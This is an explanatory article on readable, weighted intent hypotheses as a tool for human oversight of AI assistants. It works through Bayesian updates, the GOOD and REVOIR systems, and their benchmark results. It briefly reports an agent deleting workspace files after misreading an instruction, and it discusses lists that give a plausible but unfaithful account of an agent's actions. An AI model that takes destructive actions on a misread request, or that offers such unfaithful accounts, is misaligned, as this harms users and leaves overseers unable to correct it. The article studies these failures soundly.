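# Readable intent hypotheses and human oversight of AI assistants

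## What is an explicit intent hypothesis?

An intent hypothesis is a plain-language sentence that states one thing the user of an AI assistant may want. Some experimental assistants keep a list of these sentences, attach a number to each, and revise the list as the conversation goes on. The idea matters most for assistants that can take actions for the user, such as moving files, sending email or buying things. These assistants are built on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. People tend to give them short instructions and leave the rest to common sense. If the assistant misreads an instruction, the user may lose something they cannot get back. Advocates of explicit hypotheses argue that a readable list lets people catch the misreading before the assistant acts. Sceptics doubt that the list is closely connected to what the assistant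 then does.

Suppose a user types "clean up my downloads folder". At least three readings make sense:

- H1: The user wants to free disk space by deleting files that they could download again.
- H2: The user wants to find files easily, and wants to delete nothing.
- H3: The user wants to get private files out of sight.

These readings call for different actions, some of which conflict. Deleting old installers is right under H1 but forbidden under H2. Sorting everything into clearly named folders serves H2 but doesn't help with H3, since a folder called "Medical letters" is, if anything, easier for an onlooker to spot.

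Suppose the assistant starts by giving H1 and H2 a weight of 0.4 each and H3 a weight of 0.2 (all numbers in this example are illustrative). A hypothesis's weight is the system's estimate of how likely that hypothesis is. The hypotheses and their weights at a given moment make up the system's belief, a technical term here that implies nothing about whether the system has an inner life.

### Updating the weights

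The user then adds, "I'm presenting from this laptop at three". The remark contains no instruction, but most people would read the request differently after hearing it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, gives the size of the change.

The rule uses two numbers for each hypothesis. The prior is its weight before the new evidence, which is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for the three hypotheses. The likelihood is how probable the user's words would be if the hypothesis were true. Someone who only wants disk space has little reason to mention a presentation, so we assume a likelihood of 0.1 under H1. Someone who wants to find files might be looking for the slides, so we assume 0.3. Someone worried about what an audience will see on the screen has a strong reason to mention the presentation, so we assume 0.8.

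The 0.8 is the chance of the remark given H3, which is easy to confuse with the chance of H3 given the remark. Likelihoods also don't have to sum to one across the hypotheses; these sum to 1.2.

To update, multiply each prior by its likelihood, then divide each product by the total of the products:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: free disk space | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.32 = 0.125 |
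| H2: easy to find, delete nothing | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375 |
| H3: private files out of sight | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.32 | 1.0 |

The last column is the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the remark. The formula is P(H | remark) = P(remark | H) × P(H) / P(remark), where P(remark) is the 0.32 at the bottom of the product column.

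H3 has gone from the least likely reading to the most likely. Before the remark, H1 was twice as likely as H3, but the remark is eight times as probable under H3 as under H1, so H3 is now four times as likely as H1. The other hypotheses still hold half of the total probability, and most of that half belongs to a hypothesis under which deletion is forbidden. The posterior alone also doesn't determine what the assistant should do. An assistant that simply followed the most likely hypothesis would hide the private files. One that also considered how bad a mistake would be might move them somewhere the user could easily find them again, or ask first.

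If the user says more, the posterior becomes the prior for the next update. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) write the rule in this step-by-step form in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, for an assistant that recommends flights over five rounds and learns a little about the traveller's tastes from each choice.

The result is only as accurate as the numbers used to calculate it. Many people free up space before a talk because they need to install something. If that raised the likelihood under H1 from 0.1 to 0.3, the posterior would be 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and deletion would be a serious candidate again. The weights also cover only the hypotheses on the list. If the user wants to move the folder to a new laptop, the three weights will still sum to one, and reweighting them won't add the missing hypothesis.

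In working systems, a hypothesis's weight is often looser than a probability. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) start from Bayes' rule and describe weighted "intent hypotheses" in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. But because nobody can list every possible intent in plain language, they have a language model propose a handful and score how well each fits the conversation.

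### End-to-end instruction following

The usual alternative is end-to-end instruction following, in which a trained model maps the conversation directly to a response or action and keeps no separate record of its inference about what the user wants. Given the downloads request and the remark about three o'clock, such a model might move the payslips, delete forty installers or ask a question, and the user would see only the outcome. A model whose internal state strongly favoured H2 and one nearly split between H2 and H1 could produce the same tidy folder, so the user couldn't tell from the folder that the second model had come close to deleting files.

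A model can be uncertain about what a user means and leave no record of it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, from a dataset with annotated interpretations. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80%. When simply asked the question, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in no more than about 5% of the ambiguous cases.

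The recognition figure somewhat overstates how well the models recognize ambiguity. Many of them also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success reflects a general readiness to see ambiguity once someone raises the subject. GPT-4, by contrast, missed most of the ambiguous questions. The models are also old, none of them newer than GPT-4.1, but better reasoning alone has not removed the reluctance to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini, and found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

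A model may contain information about the user's intent that doesn't show in its response, though researchers can try to recover it. In the flight task, Tsvilodub and colleagues call the models' beliefs about the traveller "not transparent" and estimate them from internal activity. This takes a specialist with access to the model's internals, so an ordinary user with ten minutes until a presentation can't do it.

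A case in *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) is close to the downloads example. The testers told Clawdbot, an agent that can operate on a computer's files, to "Protect the environment", and it deleted some of the files in its workspace. The user presumably meant the planet. The audit conjectures that repeated work on files had probably biased the agent towards behaving as a personal computer assistant, for which removing files could count as protecting the local environment. If the agent had first written "the user wants unneeded files removed from this workspace", anyone could have rejected that interpretation at a glance. This supports writing the interpretation down, though a single case cannot show that the sentence would have appeared on the list, or that rejecting it would have stopped the deletion.

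End-to-end models also have advantages. A model that moves the payslips at five to three without comment has done what the user wanted, with no list to read and no extra computation. It can also draw on details of the conversation that a short list of sentences would leave out. A curious user can ask the model what it took the request to mean, but the reply is newly generated text, and nothing guarantees that it describes what led to the action.

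### Assistance games

The explicit approach comes from assistance games, a formal model of helping in which the assistant is uncertain about the user's goal and must infer it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out an influential version. A human and a robot act in the same world and both receive the human's reward, but only the human observes the parameter, θ, that determines the reward. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it by watching what the human does. In the paper's toy example, θ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the human prefers paperclips to staples. The human can make two items, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the human makes two staples, and the robot's model is that people do this whenever θ is below one third, the robot's belief becomes uniform between 0 and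 one third. The average is one sixth, so the robot's best choice is to make 90 staples. The paper also proves that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief. In principle, then, a belief can hold all the relevant information from the past about the human's goal, which is encouraging for the idea of having an assistant list its hypotheses about the user's intent before acting. But the theorem assumes an exact belief over every possible θ and perfect coordination between the human and the robot, so a list of three sentences with rough weights may leave out a good deal.

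That mathematics doesn't require beliefs to be readable by people; θ may be a row of numbers. Later work added language, at first as evidence about goals. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) treats an ambiguous instruction as a clue to the speaker's goal. When someone in a simulated maze asks for "the red key" and there are several, the assistant works out which one fits the route the person seems to be taking, whereas a literal instruction follower might fetch any of them. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) puts the goals themselves into words. It replaces the fixed θ with a set of natural-language goals that can grow and shrink during a conversation. For example, someone who sets out to buy cake ingredients may only later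 mention that the cake must contain no dairy. One claimed advantage is that both the goals and the uncertainty about them stay readable throughout.

### Overseers, audits and corrections

Here, "readable" means readable to an overseer, who is whoever checks the assistant (the user, the developer or an outside auditor). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when the risks call for it. The paper divides this work into several layers, including a person who overrides a single output on the spot, developers who watch for patterns and retrain the system, and compliance officers who enforce rules. In the downloads folder example, the user might check one list shortly before the talk, while a developer might look through thousands of lists and notice that the assistant puts too much weight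 on deletion when asked to "clean up".

An overseer audits the list by reading it and judging whether the assistant has understood the user, before or after it acts. A correction is a change to the list meant to change what the assistant does. The overseer can add, delete, reword or reweight a hypothesis. Our user might delete H1, or reword H3 to say that the private files should go to a particular folder. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "correction" differently, for a message in which the user objects after the assistant has acted. That kind of correction addresses the outcome, and it comes too late for a file the assistant has permanently erased.

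Auditing the list and correcting it meet different needs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) names four conditions for an effective overseer. Auditing fairly closely matches "epistemic access", which means knowing what to do and when, and correcting fairly closely matches "causal power", which means being able to affect the system or its results. The other two conditions are that the overseer can carry out the action and wants to reduce the risk, and a better list will not supply that motivation. Gaube and colleagues likewise hold that intervention takes both understanding and control. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. A list that looks editable but doesn't affect what the assistant does would fit that description.

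### Faithful and plausible lists

A list is faithful if it actually produces the behaviour, rather than just giving a plausible account of it. This distinction comes from research on explaining the decisions of language software. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. They give the example of a separate text generator, trained on human-written explanations, whose explanations of a model's decisions are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats it as especially important for language models, whose fluent explanations can hide unsupported reasoning.

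Two assistants could both display the probabilities 0.125, 0.375 and 0.5 and both move the payslips out of sight, even though one chose the action from the list of hypotheses and the other chose it directly from the conversation, then produced the list to go with it. Nobody could tell them apart by reading the screen. If the user strikes out H3, the assistant that works from the list loses its reason for moving the payslips, but the other may move them anyway.

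This is why Jacovi and Goldberg insist that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures only its plausibility. They are also wary of the label "inherently interpretable", which designers give to systems whose structure supposedly makes them understandable. They think this claim needs testing like any other, and the same applies to an assistant with a built-in list of hypotheses.

They also describe an imaginary explanation system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking explanations come with the correct answers, but the highlighting would reveal nothing about how the model reached those answers. A list of intentions could be useful in the same way without being faithful. If odd-looking hypotheses appeared whenever the assistant was about to make a mistake,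 the user would learn to be careful, but editing the list would not change what the assistant did.

Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, rather than expecting perfect faithfulness from any method. In the downloads folder example, the list might determine whether the assistant deletes anything but have little influence on how it names the new folders, and many users would accept that.

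The case for explicit intent hypotheses therefore depends on what readable hypotheses let an overseer do that end-to-end instruction following does not, and on whether those hypotheses govern the assistant's behaviour. The value of correcting a hypothesis depends almost entirely on whether the hypotheses govern behaviour. An audit can be useful even when they govern only part of what the assistant does, provided the overseer knows which part.

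## How do assistants build the list of hypotheses and weight it?

The three readings of "clean up my downloads folder" were given in advance, but a working assistant has to come up with its own, and no list can be complete. This is a problem for Bayes' rule, because its last step divides by a total over every hypothesis. Designers of older systems avoided the problem by fixing the possibilities beforehand, for example as places a person might be walking to, or as numbers for how much the person cares about a few measurable features. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, argue that no designer can anticipate the possibilities in ordinary conversation.

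In recent systems, a language model reads the conversation and proposes a few hypotheses, and a second step, usually another call to a language model, weights them. Published descriptions of two of these systems, GOOD and REVOIR, explain both steps in enough detail to follow. The systems' developers have also compared them with assistants that keep no list.

### GOOD's first version: likelihoods from role-play

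GOOD (GOals from Open-ended Dialogue) is designed for assistance games in which the goals are sentences rather than a fixed θ. Its developers first presented it in 2024 and have since replaced its weighting method.

The 2024 version, which Ma and colleagues describe, stays close to Bayes' rule. A language model generates text by estimating how probable each possible next word is, so it can also estimate the probability of a whole sentence. GOOD tells the model to role-play as a person with a particular goal, then measures the probability the model assigns to the user's actual words. "I'd like something sweet" is more probable from a person who wants cocoa than from one who wants noodles. In the downloads example, the model would play someone worried about private files and estimate how likely that person is to mention a three o'clock talk. Any exact sentence has a tiny probability, but only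 the ratios between its probabilities under different hypotheses affect the result.

The same method can show that the list is missing a goal. One entry on the list is an "Unspecified Goal", for which the model role-plays as a person without being told what that person wants. If the user says "I'd like something refreshing", the unspecified goal explains the remark better than cocoa or noodles does, and GOOD then prompts the model to propose new goals.

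Ma and colleagues tested the weighting separately on multiple-choice questions with five options each. A model wrote four rephrasings of every option, which made 20 candidate goals, and an answer counted as correct if the top-weighted goal was a rephrasing of the right option. The smaller of two Llama 3 models succeeded 94% of the time and the larger one 88%. Adding the unspecified goal lowered each score by one or two points. The test was fairly easy because the model scored the words of the right option against rephrasings of the same option. A real remark, like the one about three o'clock, can be much less directly related to the goal.

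Role-play likelihoods also require a model that exposes its word probabilities in full, which limited GOOD to open models at this step. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid such probabilities in REVOIR because they often shift with typos, text length and other features unrelated to meaning.

### GOOD's current version: pairwise comparison

The current version of GOOD has no likelihoods. It works as follows:

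1. The list starts with a placeholder that stands for "something else".
2. After an exchange with the user, a language model reads the conversation and the current list, and proposes new entries. Each entry is a goal set of up to eight goals that belong together, such as "a lemon cake, no nuts, not too sweet". A set can mix vague goals with specific ones.
3. A separate prompt asks the model to remove goal sets that have become irrelevant, unsafe or repetitive. The program also drops any set that has lost five or more comparisons.
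4. The program samples 30% of the possible pairs of goal sets. For each pair, a language model picks the set that better represents what the user wants, or answers that the two are equally likely or equally unlikely.
5. The program turns each set's wins and losses into a score.

A goal set's score is its win rate, α/(α+β), where α is its number of wins plus one and β is its number of losses plus one. Adding one to each count gives a set that has not yet been compared a score of one half, and it stops a single comparison from pushing the score to 0 or 1. α and β also define a beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a rate. Its mean is the score, and its variance is αβ/((α+β)²(α+β+1)), which shrinks with more comparisons. GOOD treats a goal set as certain enough to act on when the mean is at least 0.85 and the variance is at most 0.02.

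Suppose we treat H1, H2 and H3 as three goal sets, leave out the placeholder and compare every pair. After the remark about the presentation, let H3 beat both of the others and H2 beat H1:

| Hypothesis | Wins | Losses | α | β | Win rate | Posterior from Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: free disk space | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| H2: easy to find, delete nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
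| H3: private files out of sight | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | | | 1.5 | 1.0 |

A win rate measures how often one hypothesis beats the others on the same list. The win rates add up to 1.5, so they are not a posterior. If each pair is compared once and there are no ties, the win rates of n hypotheses always add up to n/2, whatever the user said. A total other than one is less odd for goal sets than for rival explanations, because goal sets can overlap. "A lemon cake" and "a cake without nuts" may both be right, so their scores need not add up to one.

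A win rate of 0.75 can't be read as a 75% chance. If the model always picks the better-supported set, the win rates are the same whether the hypotheses are nearly tied or one is far ahead. H3 would have a win rate of 0.75 if its true probability were 0.34 and the others had 0.33 each, and also if its probability were 0.98.

A hypothesis's win rate also depends on how plausible its competitors are. Suppose the model proposes three more readings, all implausible, such as the user wanting every file renamed in Latin. H3 beats them too, so it now has five wins and no losses. Its win rate is 6/7, or about 0.857, and its variance is about 0.015. It passes both of GOOD's thresholds and becomes a goal to act on, although the user has said nothing new.

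At these settings, five straight wins are always enough, but a set with one loss needs eleven wins. The variance limit has no effect, because any set with a high enough win rate has already been in enough comparisons to satisfy it. GOOD's developers chose the thresholds by trying several on one simulated shopper and comparing the quality of the results with the cost. They note that users can adjust the thresholds to suit their tolerance for risk. A higher threshold would require more wins, but the win rate still would not be a probability.

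### REVOIR: scores as weights

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues named their system for "Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning". It starts from the step-by-step form of Bayes' rule:

b_t(θ) ∝ b_{t−1}(θ) × π_user(a_t | s_{t−1}, θ)

Here θ is an intent written in plain language, b_t(θ) is its weight after turn t, and a_t is what the user has just said or done in situation s_{t−1}. The likelihood comes from π_user, a model of how users behave. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to divide each weight by the sum of all the weights.

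REVOIR only approximates this rule, because its developers had no trustworthy prior over intents and no robust way to estimate the likelihoods. It keeps a weighted particle set, a small collection of hypotheses that each have a weight. In a question-answering task, a language model proposes up to five readings of the user's question. On later turns, the model is given the old list and may keep, refine or drop each reading. In a separate prompt, it scores each reading from 0 to 10 for how consistent the user's replies are with it. A reading gets 0 if a reply contradicts it, 5 if the replies are irrelevant to it and 10 if they strongly support it. REVOIR then divides each score by the total.

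Suppose the model gave H1, H2 and H3 scores of 2, 6 and 8. Dividing by 16 gives weights of 0.125, 0.375 and 0.5, which match the posterior only because we chose the scores that way. In a household task, REVOIR converts scores for whole preference profiles with a softmax, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score before dividing by the total. A plain softmax turns 2, 6 and 8 into roughly 0.002, 0.12 and 0.88, so the choice of conversion alone can move H3 from an even chance to almost nine in ten.

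The paper describes the score as a kind of log-likelihood. If it were one, softmax would be the right conversion (given equal priors) and simple division would be wrong. Simple division is also slow to concentrate weight on one hypothesis. When one hypothesis scores 10 and four others stay at the neutral 5, the favourite gets only a third of the weight. Neither conversion includes a check that hypotheses with a weight of 0.5 are right half the time, as they should be if the weights are probabilities.

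A household assistant faces a further difficulty because a user has many preferences at once. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried two ways of representing them. A joint belief has six hypotheses, each a complete profile of what the user likes. A factored belief has 16 short statements, such as "drinks coffee with milk", each with its own probability of being true. Sixteen yes-or-no statements can describe 65,536 different users, compared with six for the joint belief. The factored probabilities don't need to sum to one, since the same person can drink coffee with milk and prefer butter to oil.

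### When the expected gain exceeds the cost of asking

REVOIR uses the weights to decide whether to ask a question. Take the simpler case, in which the assistant's action ends the conversation. The value of acting now is

V_act = the highest value, over the candidate actions a, of Σ wⁿ G(a, θⁿ) − C(a)

where wⁿ is the weight of hypothesis θⁿ, G(a, θⁿ) is how well action a would serve a user with that intent, and C(a) is the action's cost to the user. The true value of G is hidden from the assistant, so a language model estimates it.

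To value a question, REVOIR simulates a user who holds one of the hypotheses, predicts that user's answer, updates the weights on it, and calculates the value of acting on the new weights. It repeats this for the different hypotheses and takes the weighted average. Subtracting a penalty for the effort of reading the question and writing the answer gives V_ask. REVOIR asks the question only if V_ask is greater than V_act, which means the expected improvement in the action exceeds the penalty. Otherwise, it acts.

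In the downloads example, suppose an action is worth 1 if it fits the user's true intent and 0 if it doesn't, and ignore any penalty for acting. The best immediate action follows H3 and has an expected value of 0.5. If the user would answer a question clearly, the assistant could get a value of 1 in every case. The expected gain is 0.5, so a question with a penalty of 0.3 is worth asking.

Now suppose the assistant could also sort everything into neatly named folders and put those inside a single folder away from the desktop. This action would be worth 0.9 under either H2 or H3 and nothing under H1. The expected value of acting now is 0.9 × 0.875, or about 0.79, and the expected gain from asking falls to about 0.21, so the same question is no longer worth asking. The assistant is just as uncertain as before, but the uncertainty matters less because one action works well under both H2 and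 H3. An assistant that asked until it was confident about the user's intent would treat the two cases the same way.

If the user can object after the assistant has acted, acting has a second benefit, because the assistant may learn from an objection what it would have learned by asking. REVOIR estimates the chance of an objection as one minus the largest weight, which is 0.5 with the first conversion of scores above and 0.12 with the softmax. In tests with a small Llama model and generous limits on message length, allowing corrections cut the average number of questions per conversation from 5.6 to 2.6, and the simulated user made an average of 1.3 corrections. Waiting for an objection makes sense when the mistake is a wrong answer to a trivia question, but it has no benefit if the assistant has permanently deleted a file, so a designer would have to include irreversible harm in the reward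 or the cost.

### Results against assistants without a list

GOOD's main competitor is an agent that chooses its actions from the full conversation and keeps no goals. GOOD's developers tried both in a text-based grocery shop, with ten simulated customers, and in a simulated home, with four. A language model played the customers from written profiles, which told them, for instance, that they were allergic to nuts and loved lemon drizzle cake. Another language model judged the results. It rated each shopping basket from 0 to 10 for how well it suited the profile, and scored the household robot's actions out of 25. These are the average scores, as percentages, and the time for a complete run when GPT-4.1-mini did the planning:

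| Agent | Shopping score | Shopping time | Household score | Household time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, no goals | 75.5% | 3.9 min | 31.5% | 4.1 min |
| GOOD, goal sets ranked by win rate | 80.4% | 5.6 min | 66.4% | 13.9 min |
| GOOD, model simply picks the likeliest goal set | 84.1% | 7.7 min | 54.0% | 16.5 min |

The household gain is large, partly because the agent without goals often got stuck and repeated useless actions after long stretches of dialogue. GOOD's developers think the growing conversation confused the planner. If so, the list helps the agent stay organised as well as understand the user. The shopping gain is modest. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, GOOD's win-rate version scored 82.7% against the competitor's 78.3%, and took 10.2 minutes instead of 3.7. In later tests with newer models and added programming tasks, GOOD again tended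 to need more rounds and cost more.

People also rated some of the runs and agreed that GOOD did better. Their average rating for the household task was 43.8% without goals and 63.5% with goals ranked by win rate. For the shop task, it was 65.1% without goals and 74.8% with them. This is more encouraging than the result for the 2024 version, which human raters did not find significantly better than reading the full dialogue in either domain.

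The model judge is harder to trust. GOOD's developers report a correlation between human and model ratings of 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for the household task, but the three agents' average scores in the table are enough to reproduce both figures. Three averages per domain are weak evidence that the judge rates individual baskets as people do. In the household runs that people also rated, the model judge scored the two versions of GOOD 28 points apart, while the human averages differed by less than two. The human ratings therefore support keeping a list of goals, but they give little reason to think that the win rates added anything.

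The clearest result for REVOIR comes from ADAPT, a benchmark in which a robot prepares breakfast in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues measured the share of applicable preferences that the finished breakfast satisfied. REVOIR's best version reached 56 to 59%, against about 44% for an assistant whose developers had fine-tuned it to ask good questions. REVOIR also asked about a fifth as many questions. The figures below are for users whose preferences the systems had not seen in training or examples:

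| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct (alternates written reasoning and actions) | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, joint belief, no examples | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, factored belief, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, joint belief, with examples | 50.2% | 2.4 |
| REVOIR, factored belief, with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
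| Knows the true preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

All of these assistants used the same older model, Llama 3.1 70B. In the rows with examples, REVOIR needed no training, but it had substantial help from the complete preference profiles of twelve other users. Without those profiles, REVOIR with a joint belief did no better than ReAct, which keeps no list, and only the factored belief brought a clear improvement. An explicit list of hypotheses therefore does not guarantee an improvement. The gain depended on how the list divided up the possibilities and whether the model had seen other users' profiles.

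In question answering, the advantage was smaller and depended on the model. The task used questions with several valid interpretations, and a model scored the answers from 0 to 1. With GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, REVOIR gave better answers than every version of ReAct when the first answer ended the conversation. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR at its lowest limits on message length scored about the same as ReAct (0.537 against 0.541) but asked the user half as many questions (an average of 1.9 against 3.8). The higher reasoning effort that led ordinary reasoning agents to ask less brought only limited and uneven gains in correctness here.

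Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering directly without a list of hypotheses and with more than minimal reasoning, outscored all the interactive methods, including REVOIR. When the question was who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed actors from the original film, the remake and two television versions. The scoring didn't penalise length, so covering every interpretation raised its score. That is a reasonable way to handle ambiguity when the output is a paragraph, but an assistant working on a downloads folder has to choose between deleting the files and keeping them.

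All of these results come from simulated users. For REVOIR's question-answering task, GPT-4o-mini played the user, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people check a sample of its decisions. The people agreed with the simulator on whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations, but the simulator had accepted seven of the 15 answers that people rejected. REVOIR held up when the simulated user brushed off a fifth of its questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess", but real people may be vague, change their minds or misread questions in ways that no script includes.

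### Hypotheses missing from the list

Task scores depend on both the list and everything that happens afterwards, so they don't show how often the user's true goal was on the list. The multiple-choice test of GOOD's first version doesn't show this either, because its 20 candidates always included rephrasings of the right option. It measured how well the model could pick out a goal that was already listed, but a user's real goal may never have been proposed. Missing goals could also help explain why the win rates made so little difference to the human ratings, since a better ranking can't help if the right goal isn't on the list.

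If all the weights were low, an overseer could tell that something was missing, but scaling the weights to sum to one hides this. In REVOIR's question-answering task, five readings that all fit badly, with a score of 1 each, get a weight of 0.2 each, the same as if each had scored 9.

GOOD's placeholder for "something else" is a partial remedy. The comparison prompt instructs the model to choose the placeholder over any goal set that looks unlikely, so when nothing fits, the placeholder should rank first and the real entries should fall below the threshold. This depends on whether the model detects a poor fit. In the 2024 version, the unspecified goal served the same purpose using likelihoods, and it also triggered the search for new goals.

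Both systems also regenerate the list as the conversation goes on. REVOIR's proposer for household preferences is given the current probabilities and prompted to add statements about anything the conversation has revealed that the list doesn't cover. New hypotheses need weights that reflect the earlier conversation, so REVOIR either rescores the whole list or replays the conversation for each new one. Regeneration helps only after the user has said something that points to the goal missing from the list.

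An open question such as "What's the clean-up for?" could bring that out, because it lets the user name a goal that the assistant never considered. But REVOIR calculates the value of a question by simulating users who hold the hypotheses already on its list. Suppose the old installers can be deleted under all five hypotheses. Every simulated user then accepts deletion, so the expected gain from asking is zero, and REVOIR deletes the installers without asking the real user, who wants them to set up a new laptop. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that, before subtracting any penalty for asking, an answer can't lower the expected reward for an assistant that picks the best of a fixed set of actions. The proof assumes that users answer as the assistant's belief predicts, but a user whose goal is missing from the list may not.

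### Duplicated hypotheses

A language model can also propose the same hypothesis twice in different words. Suppose the list contains H3, "The user wants to get private files out of sight", and also H4, "The user doesn't want an audience to see personal documents". The scorer judges each on its own merits and gives both an 8. The scores are now 2, 6, 8 and 8, with a total of 24:

| Hypothesis | Score | Weight without H4 | Weight with H4 |
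|---|---|---|---|
| H1: free disk space | 2 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| H2: easy to find, delete nothing | 6 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| H3: private files out of sight | 8 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| H4: H3 in other words | 8 | – | 0.333 |
| H3 and H4 together | | 0.5 | 0.667 |

The weight on the idea that the user wants privacy has risen from 0.5 to 0.67 because the model phrased it twice, and a third wording would raise it to 0.75. A proper prior would prevent this by making the two wordings share the probability that belonged to H3 alone, but REVOIR's scorer has no such prior.

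The duplicate also affects whether the assistant should ask. In the first version of the earlier calculation, where an action is worth 1 or 0, the expected gain from asking falls from 0.5 to 0.33. If asking reduces the payoff by 0.4, it was worthwhile before the duplicate appeared but no longer is. If the user can object afterwards, the duplicate also raises REVOIR's estimate of the chance of an objection from 0.5 to 0.67, because the largest single weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.33. The assistant would then consider privacy more likely to be the right choice and also expect more objections to it.

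In GOOD, rewordings of one hypothesis lower the win rates of its rivals. If H3 and H4 tie and both beat H2, then H2 has one win and two losses, and its win rate drops from 0.5 to 0.4. With five wordings of H3 on the list and every pair compared, H2 would lose five times and GOOD would delete it, although Bayes' rule gave it a probability of 0.375.

Both systems rely on prompts to prevent duplicates. REVOIR's proposer in the question-answering task must merge two interpretations if the same answer would satisfy both. This test is sensible because a distinction that doesn't change the answer isn't worth listing. GOOD's pruning prompt instructs the model to remove goal sets that are "extremely repetitive", but forbids it to combine them. In both cases a language model has to notice the repetition, and near-duplicates are harder to judge than exact ones. For example, "Get private files out of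 sight" and "hide the payslips" overlap heavily but call for somewhat different actions.

A factored belief avoids some of this because each statement has its own probability, so adding a paraphrase doesn't lower the probabilities of the others. Repetition can still distort the choice of action. REVOIR scores a plan by adding up the probabilities of the preferences it would satisfy, then dividing by the total for all the preferences it would satisfy or violate, so a preference listed twice counts twice. Treating the statements as independent also discards information about which ones go together. For example, a user may want either to free disk space or to keep every file, but be very unlikely to want both. A list of complete readings can represent this, but two separate probabilities of 0.5 can't.

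## What can an overseer do with the list that instruction following does not allow?

With a list of hypotheses, an overseer can step in after the assistant has interpreted a request and before it acts. Advocates claim this lets the overseer catch a misreading before it leads to something irreversible, tell whether a mistake came from a wrong belief or a bad choice, rule out a hypothesis, and keep a record to study later. The downloads folder example shows how a correction would work.

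### A worked correction

After the user's remark about the presentation, H1, H2 and H3 have weights of 0.125, 0.375 and 0.5. To choose an action, the assistant also needs utilities, which are numbers for how good each action would be if a given hypothesis were true. Suppose they are as follows (again, the numbers are illustrative):

| Action | Utility under H1: free disk space | Utility under H2: easy to find, delete nothing | Utility under H3: private files out of sight | Expected value | Expected value without H3 |
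|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete installers | 10 | −10 | 0 | −2.5 | −5 |
| Sort into folders | 2 | 10 | 2 | 5.0 | 8 |
| Hide private files | 0 | 1 | 10 | 5.375 | 0.75 |

An action's expected value is the average of its utilities under the hypotheses, weighted by each hypothesis's probability. For sorting, it is 2 × 0.125 + 10 × 0.375 + 2 × 0.5 = 5.0. Hiding the private files has a slightly higher expected value, 5.375, so the assistant hides them.

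Now suppose the user reads the list first and strikes out H3, because the audience will see only the slides. The remaining weights add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives 0.25 for H1 and 0.75 for H2. Sorting is now worth 8 and hiding 0.75, so the assistant switches to sorting the folder without the user having to name an action.

Striking H3 also preserves what the assistant learned about H1 and H2 from the remark. They were equally likely before the remark, which made H2 three times as likely as H1, and removing H3 doesn't change that ratio.

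Some corrections don't change the action. If the user strikes out H1 instead, hiding is still the best action, with an expected value of 6.1 against 5.4. But reducing H3's weight from 0.5 to 0.47, and sharing the difference among the other hypotheses in proportion to their weights, is enough to make sorting the best action. The weights alone don't show how close the decision is, so an overseer would benefit from seeing the expected values too.

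Striking out a hypothesis can also make the assistant overconfident. The best expected value has risen from 5.375 to 8, although the user has only rejected H3 and hasn't endorsed H2. If the user is packing up the folder for a new laptop, the right correction is to add that hypothesis. But a new hypothesis needs a weight, and a utility for every action. Few users would want to supply those numbers, so a language model would probably have to estimate them and could get them wrong.

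All of this assumes the assistant computes its action from the list alone. If it also uses the conversation, the remark about three o'clock can still influence the action.

### Catching a misreading early

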